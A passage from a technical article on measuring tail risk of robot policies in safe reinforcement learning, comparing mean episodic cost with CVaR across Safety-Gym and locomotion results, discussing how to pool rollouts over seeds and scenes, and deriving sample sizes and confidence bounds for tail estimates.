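On PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian has a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, and OQ-SAC has a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Both have returns of practically zero. No method with a substantial return passes on the mean in these navigation results, so checking return alongside mean cost would have ruled out all three. This makes the disagreement between the mean and CVaR less important in practice, but it still matters. OQ-SAC's worst rollouts cost eight times the budget on average, whereas its low return and low mean cost alone would suggest a robot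 that is useless but harmless.

On this task, OQ-SAC's CVaR is ten times its mean cost, the maximum possible, and SAC-Lagrangian's is 9.5 times its mean. In both cases, nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of rollouts.

These figures are averages over trained policies, so they can suggest a disagreement between the measures that no single policy shows. OQ-SAC's CVaR on PointPush1 has a standard deviation of 139 across three seeds, so at least one of the three policies must have a CVaR of about 300 or more. Because a policy's mean is never less than a tenth of its CVaR, that policy has a mean of at least 30 and fails on both measures. The SAC-Lagrangian result is firmer because its standard deviation of 18 is small enough to guarantee that all three policies pass on the mean and fail on the tail.

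The same arithmetic shows that the mean and the CVaR can disagree about individual policies even when their averages agree. PPO-Lagrangian has an average CVaR of 15 on Ant and 18 on Hopper, yet Tetteh and Fleming report that at least one of its policies on each task is not tail-safe. Its average means over three seeds are 4.1 and 7.5, so no single policy can have a mean above about 12 on Ant or 23 on Hopper. At least one policy on each task therefore passes on the mean and fails on the tail. The OQ-SAC policy on Walker2d with a CVaR of 28.3 does the same, because its mean cannot be above about 12. It misses the budget narrowly and would have met it with 33 fewer violations in total across its worst ten rollouts.

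*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports results from a different simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, where a car has to reach a target. The budget is again 25. Twelve trained policies completed 20 rollouts each, and eight had a mean cost within budget. Six of those eight had at least one rollout that cost more than 100 and another that cost more than 25. CVaR is the mean of the worst tenth of rollouts, here two, so it is above 62.5 for each of these six policies. The other two policies have mean costs of about 3, so their CVaR could be as high as about 30, and either could be within budget or over it. Because each CVaR depends on only two rollouts, repeating the test might change several of these verdicts.

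### Policies that change places

The mean and CVaR can also rank methods in opposite orders, as they do on PointGoal2. SAC-Lagrangian has the lowest mean and the highest CVaR there, PPO-Lagrangian has the highest mean and the lowest CVaR, and OQ-SAC is in between on both.

The two figures together explain why. The worst tenth of rollouts contributes a tenth of CVaR to the mean, so the average cost of the other nine tenths is

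$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[C] - 0.1\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)}{0.9}.$$

The cost in ordinary rollouts is about 8 for SAC-Lagrangian, 25 for OQ-SAC and 67 for PPO-Lagrangian. SAC-Lagrangian usually has a low cost but has a few disastrous rollouts. PPO-Lagrangian ordinarily exceeds twice the budget by a wide margin, though its worst rollouts are less extreme. Someone who wants to limit total damage would choose SAC-Lagrangian, and someone more worried about the worst rollouts would choose PPO-Lagrangian, although neither is acceptable at a budget of 25. The evidence for this reversal is not strong, because with three seeds per method, the gap of 178 between the two methods' CVaRs is only about twice its standard error.

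The large table allows 24 comparisons between two methods on the same task, and in six of them the method with the lower mean cost has the higher CVaR. In two of the six, the CVaRs differ by less than 3%, far too little to call a difference. The other four are the three pairs on PointGoal2 and the comparison of OQ-SAC with PPO-Lagrangian on CarButton1. On PointGoal1, the four methods other than CPO have the same order on both measures. So the mean usually predicts which of two methods has the worse tail, but it can be badly wrong when one method spreads its cost over many rollouts and the other concentrates it in a few.

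When costly rollouts are rare enough, the mean and CVaR rank policies in the same order. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that if less than a share α of rollouts go wrong, the worst share α contains all of them, and CVaR moves exactly with the mean. In terms of cost, CVaR is then the mean divided by α. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian are both close to this case, and their order is the same on both measures. For a robot that fails once in a thousand rollouts, ranking by CVaR at α = 0.1 would add nothing to ranking by the mean, though a budget on CVaR would still differ in strictness from a budget on the mean.

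Other measures also disagree. Fan and colleagues found that unsafe rates and severity scores order some VLA policies differently. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) found a similar conflict between mean cost and collision rate for a wheeled robot among obstacles. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step within half a metre of an obstacle, and a collision ends the rollout. RCPO, which constrains average cost, has the lowest mean cost (1.17) but collides in 4.0% of rollouts, while VIA, which constrains CVaR, has a mean cost of 1.52 and collides in 1.7%. Both collision rates vary by 4.9 percentage points across five training seeds, so this reversal could easily be chance.

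A wider comparison in the same study provides stronger evidence. All five methods with a safety constraint have a mean cost below 4, well under the training threshold of 10, yet their collision rates range from 1.7% to 36%. SAC-Lagrangian has the highest collision rate but a mean cost of only 3.52. This is partly because a collision ends the rollout, so the robot stops accumulating cost. A tail measure of the same cost might well have the same problem, which counting collisions avoids.

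The choice of measure also affects planning. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares four possible trajectories for an autonomous car using the expected value, the worst case, VaR and CVaR, and no trajectory is best under every measure. A car set to accept a collision probability of 0.001 can choose a trajectory that a more cautious setting would rule out.

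### When training lowers the tail without losing return

Finding a dangerous tail is more useful if developers can reduce it. Tetteh and Fleming ask whether training can bring CVaR within budget at a similar return, which they call control "at held return". They set no fixed tolerance for "similar" because reward scales differ between tasks.

In locomotion, the choice of measure often changes which policies look safe. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean cost, has a CVaR of 597, while OQ-SAC has a CVaR of 0 and keeps 88% of SAC-Lagrangian's average return. OQ-SAC is tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five for Walker2d. But SAC-Lagrangian is tail-safe on every seed for Ant and Walker2d, and its return on Ant is higher than OQ-SAC's.

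When Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's tail penalty with a penalty on mean cost and kept its exploration method, the policies remained tail-safe on both tasks they tried, so training on a tail measure was not essential. On Hopper, the average return was also higher with the mean penalty (1246) than with the tail penalty (877), though returns varied a lot between seeds.

A stricter limit on mean cost also kept tail cost within budget in several cases. Tetteh and Fleming trained the two Lagrangian methods with mean-cost targets of 25, 10 and 5, then tested the policies against the usual tail budget of 25. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian with a target of 10 was tail-safe, but its return of 1693 was well below OQ-SAC's 2868. On Hopper, a target of 5 gave tail-safe policies with returns of 1000 for SAC-Lagrangian and 1319 for PPO-Lagrangian. No target made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah.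 Each experiment used only one training seed, so the results show that a lower target can work but not how reliably.

A tail constraint was also not sufficient. WCSAC, which penalises predicted CVaR, has a CVaR of 180 on Hopper, higher than SAC-Lagrangian's 97. It is tail-safe on Ant but fails at the task, with a return of −683. On HalfCheetah it does well on both return (2756) and CVaR (0).

Navigation was much harder. No method in either table is tail-safe on any navigation task, and Tetteh and Fleming also tried four families of stronger constraints, in 38 training runs of one seed each:

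- Thirteen runs used a critic that predicts the worst violation ahead. In one version, the policy pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and reduces the predicted violation elsewhere.
- Four runs let the policy observe how much of its budget remained, as in Sauté RL.
- Twelve runs used a Lagrangian whose multiplier responds to the tail of the ten latest training rollouts. For CVaR at α = 0.1, that tail is just the single costliest rollout, which makes for a noisy signal.
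- Nine runs used a critic that predicts 32 quantiles of future cost and penalised the highest of them in each state.

Of these runs, 29 were on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. In every family, return fell towards zero as the constraint tightened, but CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. The last two families, repeated on PointButton1, ended with CVaR between 200 and 420 and almost no return. Only 17 policies on PointGoal1, including an unconstrained one for reference, went through the standard test after training. The evidence for the remaining runs comes from training logs, some of which record only the mean.

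### Why the running tasks were easier

Tetteh and Fleming suggest looking at how often a policy produces a rollout that is both within budget and high in return. In 200 rollouts per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with median returns above 2900 in the safe rollouts. On PointGoal2 the safe rollouts had almost no return. On PointButton1 some had a high return, but only 7% of the total. If a policy is hardly ever both safe and successful, pushing it towards safety will mostly make it worse at the task.

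How bad the tail is at the outset seems less informative. One SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah had costs above 250, ten times the budget, in 85 of 200 rollouts, while a comparable policy on PointButton1 exceeded 250 in only six. Other methods still brought the tail within budget on HalfCheetah, but none did on PointButton1. The costs on HalfCheetah formed separate low and high groups, so training could favour a distinct kind of safe rollout.

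A plausible reason is that a speed limit is the same in every rollout, and a robot can comply by running slightly slower. In navigation, the hazards move with each rollout and may lie on the way to the goal. Tetteh and Fleming suggest the explanation about hazards but did not isolate the cause. The tasks with a controllable tail are all running tasks and the others are all navigation tasks, so the results cannot separate the effect of the cost distribution's shape from the effects of other differences between the two groups.

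They tried to separate them by varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using OQ-SAC with one training seed.

| Hazards | Return | Rollouts within budget | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Apart from the policy trained with two hazards, CVaR rises with the number of hazards. But it is already over budget with one hazard, so the experiment doesn't show the tail changing from safe to unsafe. Because the experiment used only one seed, it also can't show whether the odd result at two hazards is more than an unlucky training run.

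That odd result is still the clearest example of how an exceedance rate can mislead. The policy stays within budget in 94% of rollouts, the best rate in the table, and would easily meet a requirement that at most 10% go over. Yet its CVaR is nearly three times that of the policy trained with one hazard, because its six rollouts over budget have an average cost between 177 and 194, while the one-hazard policy's ten average 40.9. The policies with four and sixteen hazards have almost the same exceedance rate, but one has nearly five times the CVaR of the other.

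McCarthy and colleagues had better results in navigation. On a modified PointGoal1, averaged over ten training seeds, the version of ORAC trained at α = 0.25 had a CVaR of 10.0 at that level, equal to the budget, and a return of 32.8. SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR of 31.0 and a return of 35.1, so ORAC's CVaR was two thirds lower and its return about 7% lower. On PointButton1, training at α = 0.5 reduced CVaR at that level from 29.4 to 9.6 and return from 14.6 to 13.9, but at α = 0.25, CVaR still exceeded the budget.

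This doesn't directly contradict Tetteh and Fleming's failure on the original tasks. McCarthy and colleagues used shorter rollouts with a coarser simulation clock, and averaged over a milder tail. A CVaR of 10.0 at α = 0.25 is compatible with anything from 10 to 25 at α = 0.1, so even their best policies may not be tail-safe at the stricter level. They also trained for 5 million steps, five times as long as Tetteh and Fleming. Longer training might therefore control the tail where tighter constraints did not, so it is too early to conclude that tail costs in navigation among hazards are uncontrollable.

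Other features of Tetteh and Fleming's experiments could also have affected the comparison. OQ-SAC uses a penalty weight fixed separately for each task, so its success in locomotion may come partly from a good choice of weight. Each CVaR is calculated from a policy's ten costliest rollouts, and most methods have only three policies. With a budget of 25, these uncertainties could change whether the Walker2d policy, with a CVaR of 28.3, counts as safe, but they are unlikely to change the result for policies with a CVaR of 0 or 475.

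### The missing figures for VLA policies

None of these experiments involves a VLA policy. Tetteh and Fleming trained small networks on a few sensor readings, with one cost signal and no camera images. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a CVaR or quantile of episodic cost for any VLA policy, so it is not known whether the policies with the lowest mean cost also have the lowest tail costs.

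Zhang and colleagues' histogram for SafeVLA comes closest to showing whether the choice of measure changes which policies look safe. Later work such as *SafeDojo* reports only one cumulative-cost number for each method and task.

Some VLA studies report distributions of quantities other than safety cost. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four public VLA policies on a real robot arm and published the full distribution of the time each took to succeed. With 30 or fewer rollouts per policy and object, comparing these distributions separated two pairs of policies that success rates could not. The same approach would work for safety costs. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) uses the 99th percentile of contact force in replayed expert demonstrations to set a force limit, so the percentile describes the experts, not the policy.

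*PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports contact forces that are the nearest thing to a tail figure for a VLA policy's own behaviour. In 50 simulated rollouts, π0.5 controlled a robot arm tracing the inside of a rubber ring, with a safety limit of 60 newtons. It exceeded the limit in 88% of rollouts and reached a maximum of 7,349 newtons. ACT, a smaller policy without a language model, exceeded the limit in 20% of rollouts but reached 8,452 newtons. ACT therefore looks safer than π0.5 by exceedance rate but less safe by sample maximum.

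These figures need checking before anyone relies on them, because the same table lists a median peak force of 8.35 newtons for π0.5. That cannot be the median of the rollouts' peaks if 88% of them passed 60 newtons. ACT's listed median of 105.4 newtons is also impossible if only 20% of its rollouts passed 60 newtons. Publishing the peak force for each rollout would resolve the discrepancy and let readers calculate a CVaR.

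## What the tail is taken over: rollouts, training seeds or scenes

Even when an evaluator publishes the cost of every rollout, two readers can calculate different CVaRs. One might pool all the rollouts and average the worst tenth. The other might calculate a CVaR for each trained policy or each scene and then average those. The results can be far apart because the worst tenth of the pooled rollouts may come mostly from a few policies or scenes, while the second method gives every policy or scene equal weight.

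### Levels of variation

Developers who evaluate a training method usually run it with several seeds, which produces one policy per seed. They test each policy in a number of scenes or on different objects, and may repeat each test several times. Episodic cost can vary between policies, between scenes or objects, and between repeated runs.

| Source of variation | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
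|---|---|---|
| Repeated rollouts in one scene | Policy and scene | How badly can this robot behave in this home? |
| Scenes or objects | Policy | How badly can this trained policy behave in homes like those tested? |
| Training seeds | Training method | How bad a policy might this method produce? |

Someone who buys a robot gets one trained policy, so the other policies that the same method might have produced don't affect them. They need the tail over that policy's own rollouts, preferably in homes like theirs. A developer choosing a training method has no finished policy yet, so they need to know how much the policies from each method differ.

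Some tests merge the rollout and scene levels. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, every rollout has a new layout, so 100 rollouts cover 100 scenes. This estimates risk across layouts efficiently, but a single costly rollout doesn't show whether the robot always does badly in that layout or was unlucky once.

### The order of averaging

Suppose that a method produces two policies and an evaluator runs each 100 times. The first policy costs 0 in every rollout. The second costs 100 in 20 rollouts and 0 in the other 80. At α = 0.1, the same 200 costs give these results:

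| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| CVaR of each policy, then the average | (0 + 100)/2 = 50 |
| CVaR of all 200 rollouts pooled | 100 |
| CVaR of the worse policy | 100 |
| Mean cost of each policy, then CVaR across the two means | 20 |

The pooled tail is the worst 20 of 200 rollouts, all of which came from the second policy. For the last row, the evaluator first reduces each policy to its mean cost, 0 or 20, and then takes the tail across the two policies, which is the larger mean, 20. Only this last figure is within a budget of 25, although the second policy on its own has a CVaR of four times the budget.

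When the groups have equal numbers of rollouts, the pooled CVaR is at least the average of the group CVaRs, because CVaR is concave in the distribution. The two are equal when the same cost threshold cuts off the worst share α of every group. The pooled CVaR can also exceed the worst group's CVaR, as in the earlier kitchen and hallway example.

Tetteh and Fleming's published tail figures are averages of the CVaRs of separate policies, so pooling the rollouts would give figures at least as high, though no higher than the published mean divided by α. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, with an average CVaR of 475 and a mean of 55, the pooled CVaR is between 475 and about 550.

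Their Walker2d result shows that whether a method meets its cost budget can depend on how the training seeds are combined. OQ-SAC has an average CVaR of 10.7 and a mean of 2.4, so its pooled CVaR is at most about 24. Both the average and the pooled CVaR are within the budget of 25, but the method fails if every training seed has to pass, because one of the five policies has a CVaR of 28.3. The pooled CVaR describes the risk to a customer who receives one of the five policies at random and runs it once. It understates the tail cost for a customer who runs the failing policy every day.

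### Measuring reliability across training runs

Chan, Fishman and colleagues gave the two tails separate names in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). Their "risk across runs" is the CVaR of final performance across training runs, with one number per run. Their "risk across fixed-policy rollouts" is the CVaR across rollouts of a trained policy. Both measure reward, so the bad tail is the low end.

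Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on a set of simulated control tasks and ran every finished policy for 30 rollouts. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance; SAC is the algorithm on which SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC build. SAC was also more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but after training both ranked relatively poorly for reliability across rollouts. An algorithm that trains consistently can therefore produce policies whose performance is inconsistent from one rollout to the next. The study compares the algorithms by rank, so these results do not show how large the tails were.

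CVaR across training runs needs many runs. With 30 runs and α = 0.1, it averages the worst three. With three training seeds, as in most of Tetteh and Fleming's comparisons, it equals the worst seed's result and has all the problems of a sample maximum.

Few researchers have the resources for many training runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that studies usually used three to ten per task. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of the runs to see what a smaller study might have reported. Because the median scores varied so much between subsets, they estimated that 50 to 100 runs were needed.

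Their remedies suit comparisons of typical performance better than safety tests. They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging, so a safety evaluator who used it would discard the most dangerous policies. Their plot of the share of runs above each score is more useful here. It counts each run separately instead of first averaging runs within each task, so a single bad run stays visible, though each run's score is itself an average over 100 episodes.

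Researchers often report a confidence interval for the mean when readers want to know how much training runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this interval shrinks as runs accumulate, while the spread between runs does not. They trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On one pendulum task, 30% of PPO runs failed, but those runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead. With five runs, this is roughly the range from worst to best, but it includes the failures that occurred.

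Some recent papers report the levels separately. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) follows Chan and colleagues in using one measure for the spread across training runs and CVaR for the rollouts of fixed policies. In robotics, *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard deviation across three training seeds and a separate interval for the rollouts. On the LIBERO benchmark's long tasks, its method succeeds in 96.9% of rollouts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds and a 95% rollout interval from 95.9% to 97.7%.

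The spread across seeds includes rollout noise as well as real differences between policies. Liang and colleagues ran 500 rollouts per seed on those tasks. If the rollouts were independent, measured success rates for three identical policies with that success rate would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so 0.3 is no sign that the trained policies differ. The same caution applies to CVaR, which is noisier because it depends on fewer rollouts.

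### One bad scene or a little risk everywhere

Policy A from the first example has a cost of 100 in 10 of 100 rollouts and 0 in the rest. Suppose the test consisted of ten rollouts in each of ten scenes. The ten costly rollouts could all have happened in one scene, or one could have happened in each.

| Figure at α = 0.1 | All ten in one kitchen | One in each scene |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the scene means | 10 | 10 |
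| CVaR of all rollouts pooled | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the per-scene CVaRs | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR of the scene means | 100 | 10 |

The mean of the scene means is within a budget of 25 in both cases, so it doesn't show that one kitchen is unusable. The average of the per-scene CVaRs doesn't show this either, because the nine safe scenes dilute the bad one. The CVaR of the scene means reveals the bad kitchen but misses a risk spread evenly across scenes. The pooled CVaR detects both problems but can't distinguish them, so an evaluator should publish it with the results for each scene. The distinction matters because an operator can keep the robot out of one kitchen but can't avoid a one-in-ten risk that is present everywhere.

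Averaging within scenes first is useful when the aim is a fair mean. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested two robots in different laboratories on opening doors and drawers in IKEA shelf units with randomly generated layouts. It averages repeated attempts at each task, then the tasks in each layout, and finally the layouts. Otherwise, layouts with more doors or more attempts would count more towards the score.

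Running different numbers of rollouts per scene can also distort a pooled tail. If the bad kitchen had ten rollouts and the other nine scenes had 50 each, the ten costly rollouts would be 2% of all rollouts. The pooled CVaR would fall from 100 to 22, which is within the budget, only because the evaluator tested less in the kitchen where the robot fails. To prevent this without averaging first, the evaluator can give each rollout a weight of 1/(K·n), where K is the number of scenes and n is the number of rollouts in that scene. The tail is then the costliest tenth by weight, and the CVaR is 100 again.

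### Why ten bad rollouts may be one observation

If a robot hits the same glass door ten times, the evaluator has learned a lot about that door but little about how common such doors are. For estimating a mean, N rollouts with m in each scene are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the costs of two rollouts in the same scene. Ten rollouts in one scene with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1 independent rollouts.

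Gläßer and colleagues write the variance of their benchmark score as

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + B/J}{K},$$

where σ² is the variance between layouts in the robot's true success rate, B measures the randomness of individual attempts, J is the number of attempts per task and K is the number of layouts. More attempts reduce only B/J, so however often the robots repeat a task, the variance stays above σ²/K. Only more layouts can lower that floor.

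Their 568 trials covered only six to eight layouts for each robot and task. On shared layouts, the Spot robot succeeded in 92.7% of drawer openings and the Stretch robot in 58.1%. But Spot's rate was only 65.0% in one small subset of layouts, while Stretch's was 70.7% in another. An evaluator who tested Spot on the first subset and Stretch on the second would have ranked them in the wrong order. Running both robots on the same layouts reduces this problem, provided each layout is about as hard for one robot as for the other.

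Objects pose the same problem. Abuelsamen (2026) argues in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for robot hands, that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the evaluator tried. Five trials on each of 20 objects give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and a margin of 10 points takes about 93 objects. These figures treat all the trials on one object as a single observation, which is the most cautious assumption. If the trials were fully independent, the 100 trials would give a margin of about 10 points. Only 70 of the 113 papers state how many trials they used to calculate a reported rate.

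A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can take this clustering into account. For the pooled CVaR of one policy tested in K scenes, the steps are:

1. Draw K scenes at random from those tested, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each scene drawn, draw as many rollouts as the test had there, again with replacement and only from that scene.
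3. Pool the drawn rollouts and calculate their CVaR.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

For the policy whose costly rollouts all happened in one kitchen, the interval depends heavily on what the evaluator resamples. If the evaluator keeps the ten scenes fixed and redraws only the rollouts within them, every resample has a CVaR of 100 and the interval has no width. Redrawing all 100 rollouts as if they were independent gives an interval of about 50 to 100. With the steps above, 35% of resamples leave out the bad kitchen and have a CVaR of 0, and the rest have a CVaR of 100, so the interval runs from 0 to 100. This last interval is the appropriate one for someone with a new home, since the test found one bad scene in ten. If every scene had contained one costly rollout, all three methods would give about 50 to 100.

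The interval with no width is valid if the claim concerns only those ten scenes. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands with ten trials per task, gives both kinds of interval for success rates on its 50 core tasks. One resamples the outcomes within each task, so it excludes uncertainty about which tasks the designers chose. The other resamples the tasks first, then ten outcomes for each.

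For a claim about a training method, the evaluator has to resample training seeds as well. If every policy faced the same scenes, the evaluator should draw one list of seeds and one list of scenes, then use the rollouts for every pairing of a seed with a scene. Drawing a separate list of scenes for each seed would treat one difficult kitchen as several unrelated ones.

A bootstrap cannot make up for having too few groups. Three training seeds allow only ten different resamples, and Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals based on three runs were too narrow. A bootstrap also cannot produce a scene worse than any in the test. *HandsOn* notes that no successes in ten trials of its tasks does not mean that success is impossible. Similarly, a policy that never fails in ten trials may still fail later.

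### When the same seed gives a different outcome

Repeating a rollout with the same evaluation seed does not always give the same result. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, tested a policy twice on 40 tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Of the 675 seeds used in both passes, 46 (7%) changed between success and failure. The second pass used different graphics processors and newer versions of the code, so an exact repeat might have changed fewer results.

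Results were much less stable on one task, in which the robot puts a can in a basket. Zhou and colleagues ran it three times, and 15 of its 37 seeds succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The totals varied little, with 23, 24 and 20 successes out of 30. An overall success rate can therefore be fairly repeatable even when the set of failed rollouts changes between runs, but a tail measure depends on which rollouts fail.

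The seed may not fix the scene. The version of LIBERO that they used places some fixtures with a random generator that the seed doesn't control. RoboTwin skips any seed on which its scripted demonstration fails. That demonstration can succeed on a seed in one run and fail on it in the next, so the set of tested scenes can change too.

To reproduce a rollout exactly, Zhou and colleagues record the commands sent to the robot's joints at every physics step, rebuild the scene and apply the same commands again. This reproduced all 96 RoboTwin failures they replayed in a fresh process. Evaluators can save these commands along with the seed so that others can inspect the worst rollout.

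If rerunning the policy on one of its costliest seeds gives a high cost every time, the scene is probably the cause. If the cost is usually low, the first result was probably bad luck. But the evaluator shouldn't replace the original costs with the new ones, because that would tend to understate the tail. The worst ten of 100 rollouts were partly unlucky, so their costs will tend to fall on a rerun, while the other 90 aren't rerun and so their costs can't rise.

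## How many rollouts a stable tail figure needs

With 100 rollouts and α = 0.1, the CVaR estimate is the average of the ten highest costs. Whether ten are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An estimate is stable if a second test of the same size would give a similar figure. A guarantee requires an upper confidence bound, which is at least the true value with probability 1 − δ. This bound has to allow for costly rollouts that the test missed, so a guarantee usually needs many more rollouts than a stable estimate.

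The calculations below treat rollouts as independent. Rollouts that share a scene usually are not, so a test that repeats a few scenes many times needs more rollouts than calculated here.

### How much an estimate varies

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far it would typically move if the evaluator repeated the whole test. For CVaR, the square of the standard error in a large sample is about

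$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\max(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha,\,0)\big)}{\alpha^2\, n}.$$

*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) derives the normal approximation behind this formula from an earlier result by Chen. The variance depends only on how far each cost exceeds VaR, so most rollouts enter it as zeros.

As an example, suppose that costs follow an exponential distribution, in which higher costs become steadily rarer. If the mean is 1, the variance in the numerator is 2α − α² and CVaR is 1 + ln(1/α). The standard error as a fraction of CVaR is therefore

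$$\frac{1}{1+\ln(1/\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{2/\alpha-1}{n}} .$$

By our calculation, a standard error of 10% takes the following numbers of rollouts.

| Figure | Rollouts for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|
| Mean | 100 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 174 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 244 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 633 |

For costs like these, the tail is not much harder to estimate than the mean. With 100 rollouts, the standard error of CVaR at α = 0.1 is 13%, which is small enough to distinguish a CVaR of 10 from one of 100 but too large to decide close cases. The OQ-SAC policy that failed on Walker2d had a CVaR of 28.3 against a budget of 25. If its costs were roughly exponential, the standard error would be 3.7, which is more than the 3.3 by which it exceeded the budget, so the policy might well pass a second test.

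The 90% quantile is about as hard to estimate in this example, taking about 170 rollouts for the same relative precision. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) shows that the precision of a quantile (VaR) estimate depends on how densely costs fall around the quantile. The result assumes a continuous distribution, so it does not cover violation counts, where a sample quantile can keep jumping between two values no matter how many rollouts are run.

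### When the costly rollouts are rare

Suppose a policy costs 1,000 in 1% of rollouts and nothing in the rest. Its mean is 10 and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, four times a budget of 25. Estimating either measure with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 9,900 rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the CVaR estimate depends entirely on how many of them are costly.

| Costly rollouts in 100 | Estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 | Probability |
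|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 100 | 37% |
| 2 | 200 | 18% |
| 3 or more | 300 or more | 8% |

An evaluator who only compared the estimate with the budget would therefore call this policy tail-safe in 37% of tests. A standard error from the same rollouts would not help, because a sample of zeros has a standard error of zero.

When costly rollouts have a probability p below α and all cost the same, the squared relative standard error is

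$$\frac{1-p}{p\,n}$$

for both measures. The tail mass drops out, as does the size of the cost. For a 10% standard error, the test has to include about 100 costly rollouts, which takes 9,900 rollouts at p = 1% and 99,900 at p = 0.1%. If severity also varies, the number rises further. With exponentially distributed severity, for example, it roughly doubles, to 19,900 at p = 1%.

The number of rollouts needed depends much more on how rare the costly event is than on the choice between the mean and CVaR. Switching to the mean because CVaR looks noisy helps when costs are spread out, but not when they come from a few rare failures.

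### Why the usual estimate runs low

The average of the worst share α of observed costs is, on average, no higher than the true CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula gives a short proof. Applied to a sample, it defines the estimate as the smallest value, over all s, of

$$s+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(C_i-s,\,0).$$

If s is the true VaR, the average of this expression over repeated tests is exactly CVaR. The estimate is the expression's minimum over s, so in every test it is at most the value at the true VaR. Its average therefore cannot exceed CVaR.

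For exponential costs with a mean of 1, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.30. With 100 rollouts, the estimate averages 3.26, about 1% too low. With ten rollouts, the estimate is the sample maximum, which averages 2.93, or 11% too low.

The shortfall can be large even with 100 rollouts. Policy A has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its rollouts and zero in the others, so its CVaR is 100. If only eight of 100 test rollouts are costly, the estimate is 80. If twelve are, the estimate is still 100, because the ten worst rollouts can't have a cost above 100 each. By our calculation, the estimates average 88.

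Averaging CVaR over several training seeds makes the result less noisy but does not remove this shortfall. To reduce it, the evaluator has to run more rollouts per policy.

### Bounds for quantiles and failure rates

Vincent and colleagues give upper confidence bounds that hold for any number of rollouts above a stated minimum and do not require a formula for the cost distribution. They assume that rollouts are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the simulator reproduces the robot's real behaviour exactly. They acknowledge that neither assumption is ever quite true. The method also works with rollouts on hardware, which removes the second assumption if the robot is tested in the conditions where it will be used.

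The upper bound on VaR is one of the observed costs. For the 90% quantile, it can be the largest cost from n independent rollouts. This bound is too low only if every observed cost is below the true quantile, which has a probability of at most 0.9ⁿ. Since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, 29 rollouts are enough for 95% confidence, whatever the cost distribution.

With more rollouts, the evaluator can use a lower cost as the bound. The rule is to take C₍ₖ₎ for the smallest k that satisfies

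$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\,1-\alpha)\le k-1\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta ,$$

where Bin(n, 1 − α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α. For 100 rollouts, α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, k is 96, so the fifth-largest cost bounds the 90% quantile. The sixth-largest just misses, with a confidence of 94%.

For failure rates, the bound is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest failure probability that would still produce as few failures as observed with probability at least δ. If none of 100 rollouts exceeds the limit, the true failure rate is at most 3.0% with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The bound rises to 8.9% with four failures and 10.2% with five.

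The two bounds give the same result because at most four of 100 rollouts exceed a limit if and only if the fifth-largest cost is within it.

### A bound for CVaR

The corresponding bound for CVaR comes from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), who introduced it in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* and found it tighter than an earlier one in most of their experiments. Vincent and colleagues restate it in a simpler form. It starts from a margin of error for the whole distribution of costs,

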